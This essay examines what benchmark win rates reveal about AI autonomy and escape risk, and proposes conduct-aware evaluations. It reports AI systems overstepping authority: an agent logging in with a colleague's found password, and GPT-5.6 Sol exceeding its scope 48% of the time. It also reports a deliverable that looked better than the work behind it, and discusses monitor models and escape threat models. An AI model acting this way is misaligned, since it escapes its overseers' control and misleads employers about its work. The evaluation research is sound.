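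One AI system is a less reliable check on another when both make errors for the same reasons. If the worker and the critic are copies of the same model, both may misunderstand the same tax rule, and the critic will then approve the error. A critic that catches nine in ten random slips might catch almost none of these shared errors.

A 36% chance of completing a 50-step plan is poor for an employer, but it may still be too high for someone worried about the system escaping. With three independent attempts, the system would have about a 74% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters if failed attempts have few consequences and nobody notices them. If people shut the system down after its first failure, it gets only one attempt.

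Researchers also measure long tasks more directly, using a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a person and still be one the model reliably completes. The measure assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety considers this accurate in specific domains such as coding, but found that it fits the Remote Labor Index poorly. The hours a task takes a person are evidently a poor measure of how many steps an AI system could fail at. Using a time horizon from coding to predict how long a system could run a business unaided is therefore a large extrapolation. A test that follows the system over many real steps still gives better evidence about long projects than a win rate does.

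### What the deliverable hides

Suppose two AI systems produce identical sales forecasts. One used only the files it received. The other couldn't open a locked spreadsheet, found a colleague's password in an old email and logged in as that colleague. A judge who sees only the forecasts has no reason to prefer either, so the systems get the same win rate, even though most firms would want to switch off the second system.

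The Remote Labor Index includes a case where a deliverable looked better than the work behind it. A client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. Reviewers could discover this only by opening the model, and a comparison of the pictures alone might have favored GPT-5.5.

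An automated judge is especially likely to miss such problems. The Center for AI Safety built one that opens both deliverables in real applications, and adjusted it until its acceptance rate matched the human reviewers' on earlier models. On newer models it accepted far too many projects: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, against 6.3% for human reviewers, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, against 8.3%. The Center attributes this to the need to operate professional software to check the work properly, which is also difficult for the AI workers. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so people reading a leaderboard could miss this kind of failure.

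Some conduct leaves traces in the deliverable. An accountant can often tell from a budget whether its author checked the sums, and invented cases in a legal memo show that nobody looked them up. But a slide deck doesn't show whether its author messaged the wrong client, deleted a backup or made an unnecessary copy of a customer database.

The clearest evidence that a model can do good work and still behave badly is in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when tested without its deployed safeguards. The same model had one of the highest GDPval-AA ratings in July, and that rating would not have alerted a customer to this behaviour.

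GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised scope in 0% of cases. This is a large improvement, but how reassuring it is depends on the number of cases, which the launch post doesn't include. With no violations in 100 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. A test with impossible tasks also covers only one reason a model might exceed its scope.

Win rates show even less about how a system chooses goals. In GDPval, the request supplies the goal. A system that draws a good stage plot has worked toward that goal through many small steps, so the score shows some ability to pursue an assignment. It doesn't show whether the system would find work for itself, keep going after someone told it to stop, or adopt a goal that nobody gave it.

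*AutoBuddy* (2026) tests the most ordinary of these abilities, finding work without being asked. It simulates an organisation with email, chat, calendars and files, places an AI agent in one employee's workspace, and scores which tasks the agent finds and how it carries them out. An agent that notices an unanswered customer complaint and replies to it is more autonomous than one that waits for a request. But it is still serving its employer, so a high score would not be a sign that the agent wants to escape control.

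### How much should a high win rate change an estimate of risk?

Win rates are early evidence of broad skill. A system that stayed outside human control for months would probably need to plan, write persuasively, handle money and understand institutions. GDPval covers 44 occupations, so one narrow trick is unlikely to explain how much scores have risen since GPT-4o. The test is also safe to run because it measures these skills on ordinary office work.

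But the skills that matter most for escape may not correlate with office skills. A system could be poor at slide layout and excellent at breaking into computers. Meta's Muse Wonder Full ranked fourth overall on the launch leaderboard of SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*, so an assessor who looked only at the overall score would have examined three other models first. Yet Kan and colleagues call Meta's model the best available for cybersecurity by a meaningful margin, because safety filters hold back some of its rivals.

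A rough calculation shows how much an assessor could learn from a win rate about whether a model can complete a month-long project alone. Suppose the assessor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has this ability, and that 90% of models with the ability and 60% of models without it score above 80% on GDPval.

| GDPval result | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 20% | 27% |
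| Below 80% | 20% | 6% |

These numbers are invented, but the asymmetry is realistic. Almost any system that can do a month of varied work should be able to do a day of it, so a low score is fairly strong evidence against the ability. Many systems can do a day's work with complete instructions but not a month's work without them, so a high score is only weak evidence for it. A rising win rate therefore removes a reason for reassurance but doesn't prove that a system is dangerous.

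A win rate should hardly change the estimate of a model's goals and conduct. Nobody has shown that models which beat professionals more often are more or less likely to exceed their authority. The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra came with better conduct, but two models from one company are too few to show a trend.

A risk assessment therefore needs several measures that answer different questions:

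| Measure | What it is evidence about | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against professionals | Breadth and quality of skill on single tasks | Long projects, conduct and goals |
| Time horizon | How long a task the system can finish | Work unlike the test tasks, conduct and goals |
| Tests of conduct | Whether the system stays within its authority | Situations the test doesn't include |

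In the GPT-6 Astra post, OpenAI reports the conduct test separately from the scores for professional work and computer use. This is right, because if the results were averaged, a better spreadsheet could offset an unauthorised login.

### What a pairwise test of autonomy would have to show its judges

An evaluator could still use pairwise comparison to study autonomy, but the judges would have to compare how two systems behaved, not just what they delivered. Each judge would need at least:

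- the original goal, along with the system's permissions and budget
- a record of its actions, including messages, purchases and changes to files
- every point at which a person helped, corrected or stopped it
- the state of the company's computers and records before and after
- the deliverable

The goal should be vague enough that the system has to decide what to do. For example, the evaluator might ask the system to find out why a regional office is losing customers and do something about it, rather than ask for a sales forecast with a specified layout. The simulated company should contain out-of-date files, colleagues who answer questions, and at least one obstacle that the system could get past by breaking a rule.

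Some of the parts already exist. AutoBuddy computes the correct outcome from the simulated company's records, including who should receive a message and what each record should contain at the end. *Workerville* (2026) combines 210 workplace tasks with 16 ways of setting up the organisation and evaluates the agent's safety from its actions. The task and its risks stay the same while the organisation changes, so a researcher can make a pairwise comparison of the same model's behaviour in two settings. Any difference is more likely to come from the setting than from the difficulty of the work.

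Judges should answer separate questions about each system's result, how much help it needed and how it behaved. A pairwise comparison is not enough to judge conduct. If one system read a colleague's private email and the other deleted the customer database, the first would win, but neither should work unsupervised. Any serious breach should count as a failure, regardless of how the other system behaved.

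Comparing AI systems with professionals would be harder than in GDPval. Judges who saw a record of actions would quickly recognize the human, because people take lunch breaks and can't open 40 files in a minute. The evaluator could hide the timing, but then judges couldn't see how the system handled waiting or deadlines. Comparing two AI systems avoids this problem but removes the human standard.

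The records would also be long. GDPval's experts already need over an hour to compare finished files, and a project lasting several weeks could involve thousands of actions. An AI model could pick out suspicious actions for a human judge. Because the judge would not see anything the model missed, the evaluator would need to test the model on records containing planted breaches.

Even with better judges, a test with too few projects will probably miss rare behaviour. If a system does something dangerous in one project out of 1,000, a test with 220 projects has only about a 20% chance of catching it. The evaluator would need about 3,000 projects for a 95% chance. A few hundred comparisons are enough to show that one system usually does better work than another, but far too few to show that it can be trusted to work alone.
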